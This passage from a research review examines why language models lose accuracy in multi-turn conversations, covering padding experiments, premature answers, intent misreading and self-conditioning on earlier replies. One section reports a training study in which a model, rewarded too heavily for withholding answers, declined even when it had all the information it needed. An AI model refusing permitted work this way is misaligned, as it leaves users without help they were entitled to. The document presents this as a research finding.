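Liu's other main finding is that similar statements reduce accuracy far more than neutral ones. When the padding consisted of sentences giving codes for the river and other things, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But some of these sentences gave the river a different code, and nothing in the text indicated which code was right, so even a careful human reader could not have known. In shorter texts where no sentence contradicted the right one, accuracy stayed at 97% or above, so the result is mainly about contradictions. Conversations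 can also contain contradictions, for example when a user changes a requirement and the old version stays in the history, but the order of the messages usually shows which version is current.

The term "context rot" comes from the company Chroma's 2025 tests of 18 leading models and refers to a decline in performance on long inputs. According to Liu, the tests changed length and content together, so they cannot show which caused the decline.

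Two other experiments from 2026 also suggest that problems attributed to context length can have other causes. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* gave models many separate items to process in one request. With the number of items unchanged, adding irrelevant text to each one more than doubled the context length but left success rates about the same.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on programming tasks that required increasing numbers of interdependent repairs. From the tasks with the fewest repairs to those with the most, the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens and the success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the growth in length came in the first half of that range, but success kept falling in the second. Among runs with similar context lengths, success was also lower on tasks that required more repairs. Long conversations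 that fail are often about hard problems, and the difficulty may explain both the length and the failure.

Models differ greatly in how much their accuracy falls as the input gets longer. In the *MIRAGE* experiment, GPT-5 kept 94% of its correct answers when the length grew from 23,000 to 80,000 tokens, while Qwen3-VL-8B kept 22%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer leading models may do better. However, the cleanest padding tests used small models.

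### Whether length explains the loss in conversation

Conversation length probably doesn't explain the 39% average loss that Laban and colleagues measured. Their longest task, summarising, stayed under 20,000 tokens. The other five typically fit within 8,000, which is short for the models they tested. GPT-4o also became much less reliable when a task was split across only two messages.

GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when a final message repeated all the pieces of the task, even though this made the context longer. The message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and gave it another attempt, so the repetition may not account for the whole gain. But if length were the main problem, a longer context should not have produced so large a gain.

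None of this completely rules out length as a cause, because Laban and colleagues did not test it directly by padding the single complete message to the length of the conversation.

### Text inserted before each message

As a conversation grows, a model can get worse at one part of a task while barely changing on another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, a ledger of 400 entries, one per message. For each entry, the model had to add two numbers, raise a running count by one, and report whether the entry's code had appeared before. Each step is easy, so the errors show which ability the growing conversation affects.

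Without any extra text, the model's count was right at all 8,000 steps of 20 runs and its additions stayed about as accurate throughout, but it got worse at recognising repeated codes. The chance of a first error of this kind rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. In the late errors, the model missed repeats from 150 or 300 entries back or reported new codes as old. It recognised repeats from 5 or 40 entries back no less reliably than before. The error rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error in the history, though few errors were left to count.

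Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each entry. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions showed no clear change. A quarter of the way through, the inserted text had added only about 800 tokens to a context of about 5,900. This modest increase can't easily explain why a previously perfect count failed in every run.

A follow-up with 200 entries per run kept the irrelevant text and added a short line after it. The table shows how often the count failed.

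| Text before each entry | Runs with a wrong count |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text only | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text, then the last correct count | 0 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text, then a neutral line as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |

The reminder helped because it contained the right number, or perhaps because its wording resembled an instruction. The neutral line (bottom row) shows that the added tokens alone do not explain the improvement. Serval's software supplied the right number each time, and a real application would need its own reliable record of it. The experiment used one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, so a stronger model might keep count without help. Scoring each part of a reply separately is still useful for any model, because it can show that the model has lost track of one item while handling the latest message correctly.

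### Neglect of the middle turns

The position of information in a conversation may also affect whether the model uses it. Laban and colleagues looked for this in their summarising task, where the user supplies two documents per turn and the model writes an updated summary each time, citing its sources. After two turns, the citations divided almost equally between the two pairs of documents. By the eighth turn they were uneven:

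| Turn in which the documents arrived | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations in the eighth summary | 13% | 8% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 20% |

The remaining 5% or so went to documents that the user had not supplied. An even division would give each turn about 12%. The newest documents received well over that, and those from turns 2 and 3 about a third less. The researchers had assigned the documents to turns at random, so the newest ones are unlikely to have been more relevant. They call the pattern "loss-in-middle-turns" and report that it was usually weaker in better models.

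These counts are evidence of an imbalance, but they don't show that dividing the documents into turns caused it. Models can also neglect the middle of one long message, and the researchers don't report the same count for summaries written from all the documents at once. If that count were just as uneven, the cause would be the documents' position in the text rather than their division into turns.

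The imbalance may also come partly from the way the model revises its own previous summary. At each turn the model can keep most of what it has already written and add something from the new documents. Documents from the first turn may then keep their citations because they were in every earlier draft, and the newest may gain citations because the latest message draws attention to them. The task also limited summaries to 300 words, so adding new material could mean cutting old material, although models often exceeded the limit in conversation.

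A missing citation doesn't always mean missing content. Each main point appeared in three documents, so a summary could include the point without citing all three. Overlooking a requirement is more serious when the user states it only once. The simplest test is to move that requirement to the last message and change nothing else. If the model now follows it in most runs, the requirement's original position was probably the problem.

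### Two controls to run

The first control is to read the exact text that the software sent to the model. A programmer can save the complete request just before it is sent. In their translation tests, Liu and colleagues had each translator send its requests to a stand-in server on their own computer, which recorded what arrived. The saved request should contain every requirement in full and under the right role, and any error reports from tools. It will also show whether a summary has replaced the early turns and which passages the latest search returned.

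A hosted service can still alter the request after that point, and an ordinary chat application usually doesn't show the request. In these cases, one can test whether the early message is still available by asking for an exact detail that appears only there and that the model could not guess, such as an unusual number. A correct answer shows that the detail is still available, but a wrong answer is inconclusive because the model may have the detail and fail to use it.

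If the model did receive the information, the padding control tests whether the conversation's length caused the failure. The tester writes the whole task as one message, then adds unrelated prose until the message has as many tokens as the failed conversation. The prose should contain nothing that resembles a requirement or a possible answer, and blank space is a poor substitute. Both the padded and the unpadded message need several runs.

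If the model does about as badly on the padded message as in the conversation, length is enough to explain the fault. If it does as well as on the short message, length alone is not the cause. Another version spreads the pieces of the task through the padding, roughly where they appeared in the conversation. If the model does badly only on this version, it has trouble finding or combining scattered information, even without multiple turns or its own earlier replies in the context.

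## Answering too early and misreading what the user wants

A model may receive every requirement and still solve the wrong problem because it guessed at missing details before the user had finished. Laban and colleagues list early answers among four likely causes of the drop in performance in conversation. According to a rival account from 2026, answering early is reasonable behaviour, and the drop comes from how models work out what a user means.

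### How an early guess can survive

In one of the school mathematics problems, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The question is how much profit he made. The expected solution applies the 150% to the purchase price, so the value rises by $120,000 to $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, which leaves a profit of $70,000.

In the conversational version, the user first asks only how much profit Josh made on his home. The user then gives the price, the repairs and the rise in value in separate messages, and finally says that this is all they know.

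In an invented example, the model answers as soon as the user mentions the repairs. It adds the two amounts and writes that the house is now worth $130,000, so anything above that is profit. The user never said that the repairs raised the value by exactly their cost, but the transcript now gives $130,000 as the house's value. When the user mentions the 150%, the model applies it to that figure and reports a profit of $195,000. The last message adds no facts, so nothing contradicts the answer, and the model repeats it.

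A model could make the same mistake if it received the whole problem in one message, since it's unclear from the wording which amount rose by 150%. But then it would have no earlier answer of its own pointing towards $130,000.

Models sometimes correct their early guesses. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a conversation about Maria, who bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. Qwen3.5-9B answered $144 before the user had mentioned the donation, then corrected this to $108 when the user's next message supplied that detail. In the house example, no later message addresses the mistaken assumption, which probably makes it harder to correct.

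### Timing and length

Laban and colleagues sorted their simulated conversations by the point at which the model first attempted a complete answer:

| First attempt came in the | first fifth | second fifth | third fifth | fourth fifth | last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |

The figures cover only Python functions and school mathematics. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer in their first reply, so the timing varied too little to study. All fifteen models scored higher when their first attempt came in the last fifth of the conversation than when it came in the first fifth, though three did best when it came in the fourth fifth.

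Answers also got longer as conversations went on. In four tasks, the final attempts were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the same kind of task given in a single message. Laban and colleagues call this "answer bloat" and suggest that models keep parts of earlier attempts that the user's later messages have made obsolete. Some of the growth may instead occur because only tasks with many pieces allow many attempts, and those tasks may need longer answers anyway. But correct Python programs were also 27% longer in conversation than in single messages, and correct database queries 14% longer. The tasks that models still solve in conversation are probably the easier ones, which should have made these answers shorter.

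Runs with longer replies scored lower in five of the six tasks. For each model and instruction, the researchers ranked the ten runs by average reply length. On Python functions, the two runs with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 and the two with the longest averaged 42.5. On database queries, the averages were 43.8 and 31.3. The exception was commands for other software, where the runs with the shortest replies averaged 41.5 and those with the longest averaged 50.8.

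### What the correlation leaves open

None of this proves that answering early causes the failure. The timing comparison pools different instructions, and the ones that prompt an early attempt may be harder. Tasks with more pieces also give an attempt more chances to fall in the first fifth.

Part of the gap between 30.9 and 64.4 may also come from the way turns were counted, because a simulated conversation stops as soon as an attempt is correct. Suppose a model solves a five-piece task at its first attempt, on the second turn. The conversation then has only two turns, so the attempt comes at the end. If the researchers divided the turn of the first attempt by the number of turns that took place, as their description suggests, this quick success counts as a late answer. A conversation could then fall into the first fifth only if the first attempt failed and at least four more turns followed.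 Dividing by the number of pieces in the task would avoid the problem.

The comparison of reply lengths is better controlled because it compares runs of the same instruction, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. However, failure could be causing the longer replies, since answers get longer with each attempt and a run that keeps failing has more attempts.

An experiment could test whether withholding answers improves performance by giving the same tasks to the same model and randomly choosing the conversations in which it must not answer until the user has finished. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) still described this as unclear. Several studies come close to running such an experiment.

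### Telling or training a model to wait

Telling a model that it may wait for more information does little. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt warning that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2. The score for writing Python functions rose by 6.7 points, but the score for writing commands for other software fell by 6.

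*Found in Conversation* tried four stronger measures on small open-weight models. One told the model not to answer until it had all the information, and another made it first assess whether it was ready to answer. The other two used a separate model or a second pass by the same model to decide whether to let an answer through. None of the four consistently improved on the unmodified model's performance, and they often made it worse. These results count against a simple version of the theory, though the models may also have misjudged when the user had finished.

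Training works better. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

The researchers rewarded the model for a correct final answer once it had all the pieces. In some training conversations they withheld pieces and rewarded the model only for declining to answer. The table shows how this mix of conversations affected Qwen3-1.7B, a small model.

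| Training conversations with pieces withheld | SHARDED score as a share of CONCAT | Declined when pieces were missing |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

The second and third rows are close to the experiment described above. Practice in conversation alone added 5.5 points, and rewarding the model for holding back an answer added another 7.6. When this reward was too large, the model declined to answer even when it had all the information it needed.

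Waiting helps more on some tasks than on others. After the same training, the larger Qwen3-8B declined to answer about twice as often when pieces of a command task were missing, but the share of performance it kept on those tasks rose only from 49.0% to 53.7%. In mathematics, the share rose from 82.4% to 94.3%. The training had covered mathematics and programming but not commands.

*Found in Conversation* also began by training models to wait or ask, but the models then held back too often. A second stage gave each model the same task in two forms, as a list in one message and as a conversation containing its own replies. It trained the model to make its final answer in the conversation closer to its answer to the list. After both stages, five models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance in mathematics. The second stage did not reward waiting, so learning when to answer probably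 explains only part of the improvement.

A model that waits also has to know what to ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with a known number of missing facts. For example, to identify an animal that can swim and may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, a model may need to ask about gills, eggs and feathers. In logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking too soon. They solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts. Unlike the simulated user in the sharded conversations, a real user may never volunteer the missing facts, so a model that stops asking may never get them.

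### Early answers as a result of training

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that answering early is a rational response to how developers train models. Training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies, so a model does better by assuming what a typical user would want than by repeatedly asking questions. That assumption is wrong when a particular user wants something else. The model may also take the user's next message as approval of its guess when the user meant it as a correction.

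The results for Qwen3-1.7B fit the first part of this argument. When the training rewarded only correct answers, the model became less likely to decline to answer a question with missing information, as the second row of the table shows.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that models habitually act too soon. In one of its Chinese-language tasks, a user sets formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine, such as a signed hold. Later the user mentions only weaker signs, such as an unsigned draft, and asks for a table of quarantine actions. The correct reply records what is known and what is pending, but doesn't include the table. Across 22 model configurations, scores on this kind of task ranged from 49.8 to 64.8 out of 100, and extra reasoning helped less than on other kinds.

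Removing the models' earlier replies barely changed this behaviour. Seventeen models averaged 56.5 with their own replies in the context and 57.3 with only the user's messages. On tasks that required the latest version of details that were often revised, removing the replies raised the average from 61.3 to 75.1. The comparison used one run per task and one judge, and individual models' scores rose or fell by up to about 10 points on the quarantine type of task. Still, the small change in the average suggests that premature action does not depend on earlier mistakes in the transcript. These tasks differ from the house sale, though, because the user openly asks for something that the agreed conditions rule out.

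### Inference and execution

Liu and colleagues divide success in conversation into working out what the user wants, which they call inference, and doing it, which they call execution. In their notation, C is the conversation so far, I is a possible intention and R is a reply:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over all possible intentions I

The last term is the probability that the model settles on a particular intention after reading the conversation. The term before it is the probability of the reply given that intention. Suppose the model chooses the intended reading of the house problem 60% of the time and the $130,000 reading 40% of the time. If it calculates correctly in 95% of cases, it will reach $70,000 in 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, of its runs, and perfect arithmetic would raise that only to 60%.

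The formula assumes that once the model has chosen an intention, the rest of the conversation has no effect on the reply. It therefore rules out cases where a model understands the request but still copies a mistake from an earlier answer.

To better infer what the user wants, Liu and colleagues put a second model, the "mediator", between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and writes one complete request, and the assistant answers only that request. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. The table gives average scores on four tasks.

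| Model | One complete message | Conversation | Conversation with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The published average for GPT-5.2 in the first column is 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.) The mediator closed 57% to 62% of the gap. GPT-4o mini scored only 54.7 with an ordinary summary of the conversation and 56.5 with a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had the facts but did not understand how the user meant them to apply.

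### Problems with the intent account

Liu and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that users leave out information that no model could recover from the conversation. That cannot explain the loss in these experiments, because the simulated user has revealed every piece by the last turn, and the CONCAT scores show that the pieces are enough. A model may still misread them in conversation, but then the fault lies in how it uses the information.

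The mediator's success doesn't show the effect of inference alone either. Besides interpreting the request, the mediator collects the details the user provided and ignores the assistant's responses, as one of its rules requires. The study has no CONCAT condition to separate these effects. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini scored 84.4 on the same four kinds of task when it received a plain list with no interpretation. The set-ups differ, so the comparison with the mediator's 73.9 is rough, but it gives little reason to credit interpretation with most of the gain.

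Under another of the mediator's rules, a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. The simulation's stopping rule makes this always true, but real users often move on without comment. The experiment also didn't test adaptation to different people, since one simulated user played them all.

Liu and colleagues claim that better models cannot solve the problem, and cite as evidence a relative degradation of "approximately 60%" that stays constant across models. They appear to have misread the results of Laban and colleagues. The relevant column gives the share of single-message performance that each model kept (50.5 to 66.1%), not the share it lost, which averages 39%. Li and colleagues read the same figures as performance kept.

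The average share is fairly similar across models, but it varies widely between tasks, as in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. A fixed penalty for misjudging the user would not obviously produce that pattern. The training results in *Found in Conversation* also contradict the claim that better training cannot close the gap, at least for school mathematics, because those models received no information about any user's habits.

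### When the user's wishes change

A misreading is more plausible when the user changes the request. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) studied three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that the food must be vegan, move the search to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The researchers built conversations that end with the original test task fully specified, so they could grade the final answer in the usual way. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy in percent.

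| Changes during the conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one complete message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details added | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

In mathematics, adding or revising details lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by only two or three points, while switching tasks lowered it by 11.5. The other columns are less regular. Late details did the most harm in web research, where they lowered accuracy more than all six changes together did. Each of these columns covers 50 or 100 problems, so small differences between rows mean little.

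Some failures came from limits on tool use rather than from misunderstanding. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software repair, largely because it used up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn, mostly on searching files.

To test inference directly, the researchers also asked GPT-5.1 after each turn of the mathematics conversations what the user currently wanted. Its descriptions scored 98% with two added details, 96% with two revisions, and 82% with two switches. So the model could nearly always describe a request that arrived in pieces, but it often lost track when the user moved to another task.

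Telling the model exactly what the user wanted did not fully restore its accuracy. In database conversations with task switches, GPT-5.5 scored 65%, compared with 80% when it was given a single message. When the researchers restated the user's full current request at every turn, so that the model no longer had to infer it, the score rose to 75%, recovering two-thirds of the loss. The remaining gap is only five questions, but accuracy stayed below 80% in the other kinds of conversation too. This suggests that earlier material can interfere with how the model carries out a request even when the user's intention is clear, contrary to the formula's assumption.

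### Separating a misreading from a bad answer

The same tests work on a single failed conversation. The user can copy the conversation and replace the last request for an answer with a request to state the task, including every assumption, without solving it. If the model describes the house problem as a 150% rise on $130,000, it has misread the request or treated its own earlier guess as part of it. If the description is right in most runs but the answers are wrong, the model is failing to carry out the task. The user can then add the correct description to the conversation to see whether the model can act on it there.

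To test whether the model answered too early, the user can start again with the same messages and ask for a one-word acknowledgement of each until the request is complete. The model then doesn't have to judge when to answer. If the final answers are better across several runs, that would show the original intermediate replies did harm. Finding out whether the harm came from the particular guesses in those replies or just from having long replies in the context would require another test that changes the replies but keeps the user's messages the same.

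## The effect of a model's own earlier replies

A mistake in one of a model's replies can affect everything that follows. Researchers measure this effect by editing the model's earlier replies, leaving the user's messages unchanged, and having the model answer again.

### How a past reply can mislead

A model can treat its own earlier mistake as a fact, as with the $130,000 value of Josh's house. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked Qwen3-4B for a research paper on novels with child narrators. The model listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, whose narrators are adults. The user then pasted in an essay that mentioned neither novel and asked for an abstract, and the model included both. When the researchers hid the model's earlier replies, it left the novels out. They call it "context pollution" when errors, assumptions or style carry over from earlier replies into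 later ones.

In an effect called self-conditioning, a model's earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely, even when it doesn't reuse any particular statement. Language models learn in training to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more. The same training lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. If the examples are the model's own wrong answers, it may give more wrong answers.

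### A running sum with planted mistakes

The cleanest test of self-conditioning uses a simple task with few other sources of error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sends a word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

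Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

This alone doesn't show that the models got worse, because even a model that is 99% accurate at every turn has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 turns without a mistake. The researchers therefore also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure also fell as the conversation went on.

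Either the growing context or the mistakes in it could explain the fall in accuracy. To separate the two, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the history had the same format and number of turns, so length could not explain a difference in accuracy between versions.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, which is self-conditioning. Length affected larger models less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better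 at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

The experiment isolates the effect well, but the task is artificial, and a history in which a quarter or half of the sums are wrong is unusual. The researchers also looked for the effect in more realistic work by reading notes on failed runs by agents in three test environments. They estimate that 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying itself or facing the same difficulty again.

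### Whether reasoning protects a model

The Qwen3 models have a mode in which they reason before each reply, and the software then removes the reasoning from the history. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to produce the most likely continuation of the text. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is gone. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

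Ordinary Gemma 3 models still became less accurate as the researchers planted more errors in the history, even when asked to think step by step. For this test, the researchers had to add written reasoning to the earlier turns. When those turns contained only answers, the models copied that format and stopped reasoning, even though the prompt told them to reason.

These results seem to conflict with those of Laban and colleagues, whose reasoning models got about as lost as the others. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. In the running sum, the user asks a complete question every turn, and the user's messages contain everything needed to answer it, so a model that reasons can ignore its earlier answers. In the sharded conversations, the first messages leave out necessary details, which reasoning cannot supply. A model that guesses them must later work out which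 parts of its reply were guesses. Reasoning may stop it from copying a pattern of errors but not from mistaking an old assumption for part of the task.

Huang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this when they gave 103 of the sharded mathematics problems to several models, including open-weight ones that reason before they reply. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers hid the models' earlier replies, so reasoning had not fully protected the models from the effect of those replies. A better test would run the same model on the sharded tasks with its reasoning on and off, and with its earlier replies visible and hidden.

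### Pollution in real conversations

Simulated conversations give a model many chances to guess wrong. To test whether a model's earlier replies matter in ordinary use, Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations of five to ten turns and had four models write new replies from different versions of the history. GPT-5 compared each reply with one based on the full history.

Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary did little harm. Three of the four models wrote new replies of comparable quality to those they wrote with the full history, and all four stayed on topic about as well. When the earlier replies were hidden completely, only one model's quality was comparable. "Comparable" here includes some cases in which the full history was clearly but modestly better. The summaries did little harm partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages were new requests that needed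 no history.

In most of these runs, the earlier replies came from the chatbot in the original conversation, not from the model being tested. The researchers also ran a version in which each model saw its own replies. In that version, hiding the earlier replies improved the results of GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, but lowered the quality of replies from Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. Some of a model's own replies may do harm, but they are not harmful in general.

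To count the harmful cases, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote with the full history in its context. Haiku flagged 104 replies (14.3%), from 59 of the 150 conversations, as polluted. In 39 of these, GPT-5.2 followed an earlier assumption or structure instead of the user's latest instruction. In 30 it reused code wrongly, and in 27 it repeated a false fact.

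The cause of a flagged error is not always clear. In one conversation, GPT-5.2 could not open a link to an economics paper, so it discussed the topic from general knowledge. When the user later asked for a summary of the paper, the model named the wrong economists as the authors. Huang and colleagues think it had probably drawn on those economists' work in its first reply. But models also invent authors at the start of a conversation.

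#### What the filler test can show

Replacing the old replies with filler of equal length, mostly passages from Wikipedia, removed the faults in all 96 cases in the three categories above. This is good evidence that length was not the cause.

However, the result is less decisive than 96 out of 96 suggests. The researchers don't report rerunning the cases with the original history, which would probably have cleared some of them too. The judge might also have reversed its verdict on others, as its average confidence in the original flags was only about 75%.

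The judge's question also makes a clean result likely. The judge is given the conversation and asked whether something in an earlier reply harmed the latest one. If it saw the Wikipedia passages in place of the old replies, it had almost nothing to find. A new reply could have made the same false claim as an old one and still passed, because the claim no longer appeared earlier in the conversation. Checking whether the new replies were correct would avoid this problem.

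The test also left out the 625 replies that the judge had not flagged, and filler may have made some of those worse. The filler is also not entirely neutral. In one retest, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies and called them "unrelated garbage text".

### Replacing every earlier reply

Li and colleagues avoided most of these problems by editing both successful and failed conversations and grading the final answers. In a procedure they call neutralization, they took finished sharded conversations from five models and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model that had produced each conversation then wrote its final reply again.

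Across 2,973 conversations, neutralization raised the average score from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain of .027 is larger than chance would explain. These models scored about .186 lower in conversation than with one complete message, so neutralization recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

The average gain came entirely from one task, writing commands for other software, where scores rose by .223. Scores on the other five tasks fell by about .012 on average.

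To check whether the shorter history caused the gain, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In a sample of 264 conversations, scores rose by .069 with the short replacements and by .068 with the long ones, so length seems to explain little of the gain. But the margin of error on the difference is nearly .04 either way, so length could still have a modest effect. The researchers also matched word counts rather than token counts, which still differed substantially in the histories they checked.

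### Why failures improve on a second attempt

In 1,924 of the conversations, the final answer could only be right or wrong. Neutralization turned 303 of the 595 failures (51%) into successes, but also turned 195 of the 1,329 successes into failures. The net gain of 108 correct answers raised the success rate from 69.1% to 74.7%.

The number of rescued failures is misleading on its own because of regression to the mean. When results depend partly on luck, a group chosen for its bad results will usually do better next time, and a group chosen for its good results will usually do worse, even if nothing else has changed. The table compares the real figures with an invented case in which an edit has no effect and every conversation has a 70% chance of success each time.

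| | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralization, 1,924 conversations | 303 of 595 (51%) | 195 of 1,329 (15%) | +108 |
| Edit with no effect, 1,000 conversations | 210 of 300 (70%) | 210 of 700 (30%) | 0 |

The useless edit "rescues" a larger share of failures than neutralization does. Real conversations vary less than this, since some tasks are nearly always easy or hard for a model and the temperature was zero, but a rescue rate still means little without the corresponding rate of harm. The net gain of 108 avoids this problem because the researchers did not choose the conversations by their first result.

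### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues tested which replies made the model do worse by replacing a single reply with "Acknowledged", sending the user's later messages again, and letting the model write new replies to them. They call this "Turn Surgery". They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with one complete message, and made 1,440 edited versions.

At least one edit improved the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, at least one edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%).

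Regression to the mean inflates these figures because the researchers selected conversations with poor results. On the right-or-wrong tasks, every selected conversation had failed, so the scores could only stay the same or rise. Each conversation also had about six chances to improve. If each new attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, six attempts would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁶).

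Luck clearly played some part. The researchers picked 60 conversations and, in each one, repeated the edit with the largest effect two more times. Only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect, whether better, worse or none, in all three runs.

To remove this bias, the researchers reran 40 of the poor conversations, all with Qwen3-14B, each from the same point but with the original reply left in place. The edited and unedited versions could then benefit equally from a second attempt, so any consistent difference between them comes from the edit.

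On average, the edited versions scored 0.085 higher than the unedited replays. Of 219 comparisons, the edited version did better in 57, the unedited one did better in 35, and 127 showed no difference. Some individual replies therefore harm later answers, but less often than the 63.7% suggests.

Replacing all the earlier replies helped these 40 conversations much more. The short replacements raised their scores by .358 over an unedited replay, and the length-matched ones raised them by .367. This is strong evidence that Qwen3-14B's own replies had contributed to its failures. It doesn't conflict with the average gain of .027, which also includes successful conversations, whose scores neutralization could only leave unchanged or lower. The replay covers just one model, so we don't know whether failures in the other four would show the same effect.

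A reply's position in the conversation is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Editing earlier replies helped slightly more often than editing later ones, and distance from the final message made almost no difference. None of the internal measures tested in Qwen3-14B, such as the amount of attention the model gave to a reply, identified harmful replies across tasks.

All these replays keep the user's messages fixed. In a real conversation, a user who received only "Acknowledged" would probably write something different next. The results therefore measure how the old replies affect the model, but not how they affect the user.

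### Video that stays in view

Models that answer questions about video show the same effect, even though they can check their earlier replies against the video. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on more than 10,000 questions. In one type of question, the user is thinking of an object in the video and gives clues such as "It collides with something blue." The same 24 video frames stay in the context throughout the conversation.

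The models were 97.0% as accurate with all the clues in a list as with a single paragraph, but 75.2% as accurate with one clue per turn. The user was a fixed script that revealed the clues word for word, so paraphrasing by a simulated user cannot explain the loss.

The researchers then edited the earlier replies in conversations about 3,218 of the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

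| Model | Original replies | Replies deleted | Replies changed to "Noted." | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 |

Deleting the models' own earlier replies helped all six models. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, since the researchers did not select questions that the models had got wrong. Planting a wrong answer in the earlier replies lowered every model's accuracy. The drop was 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B.

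Deleting replies also moves the remaining text closer together, so Suresh and colleagues masked them instead in the five open-weight models. Masking hides the replies from the model without moving the other text. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points, much as it had with deletion. In the four models for which they report the comparison, masking recovered between 25% and 75% of the gap between the conversation and a single message, a much larger share than neutralization recovered in the text conversations. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as splitting the question across separate turns.

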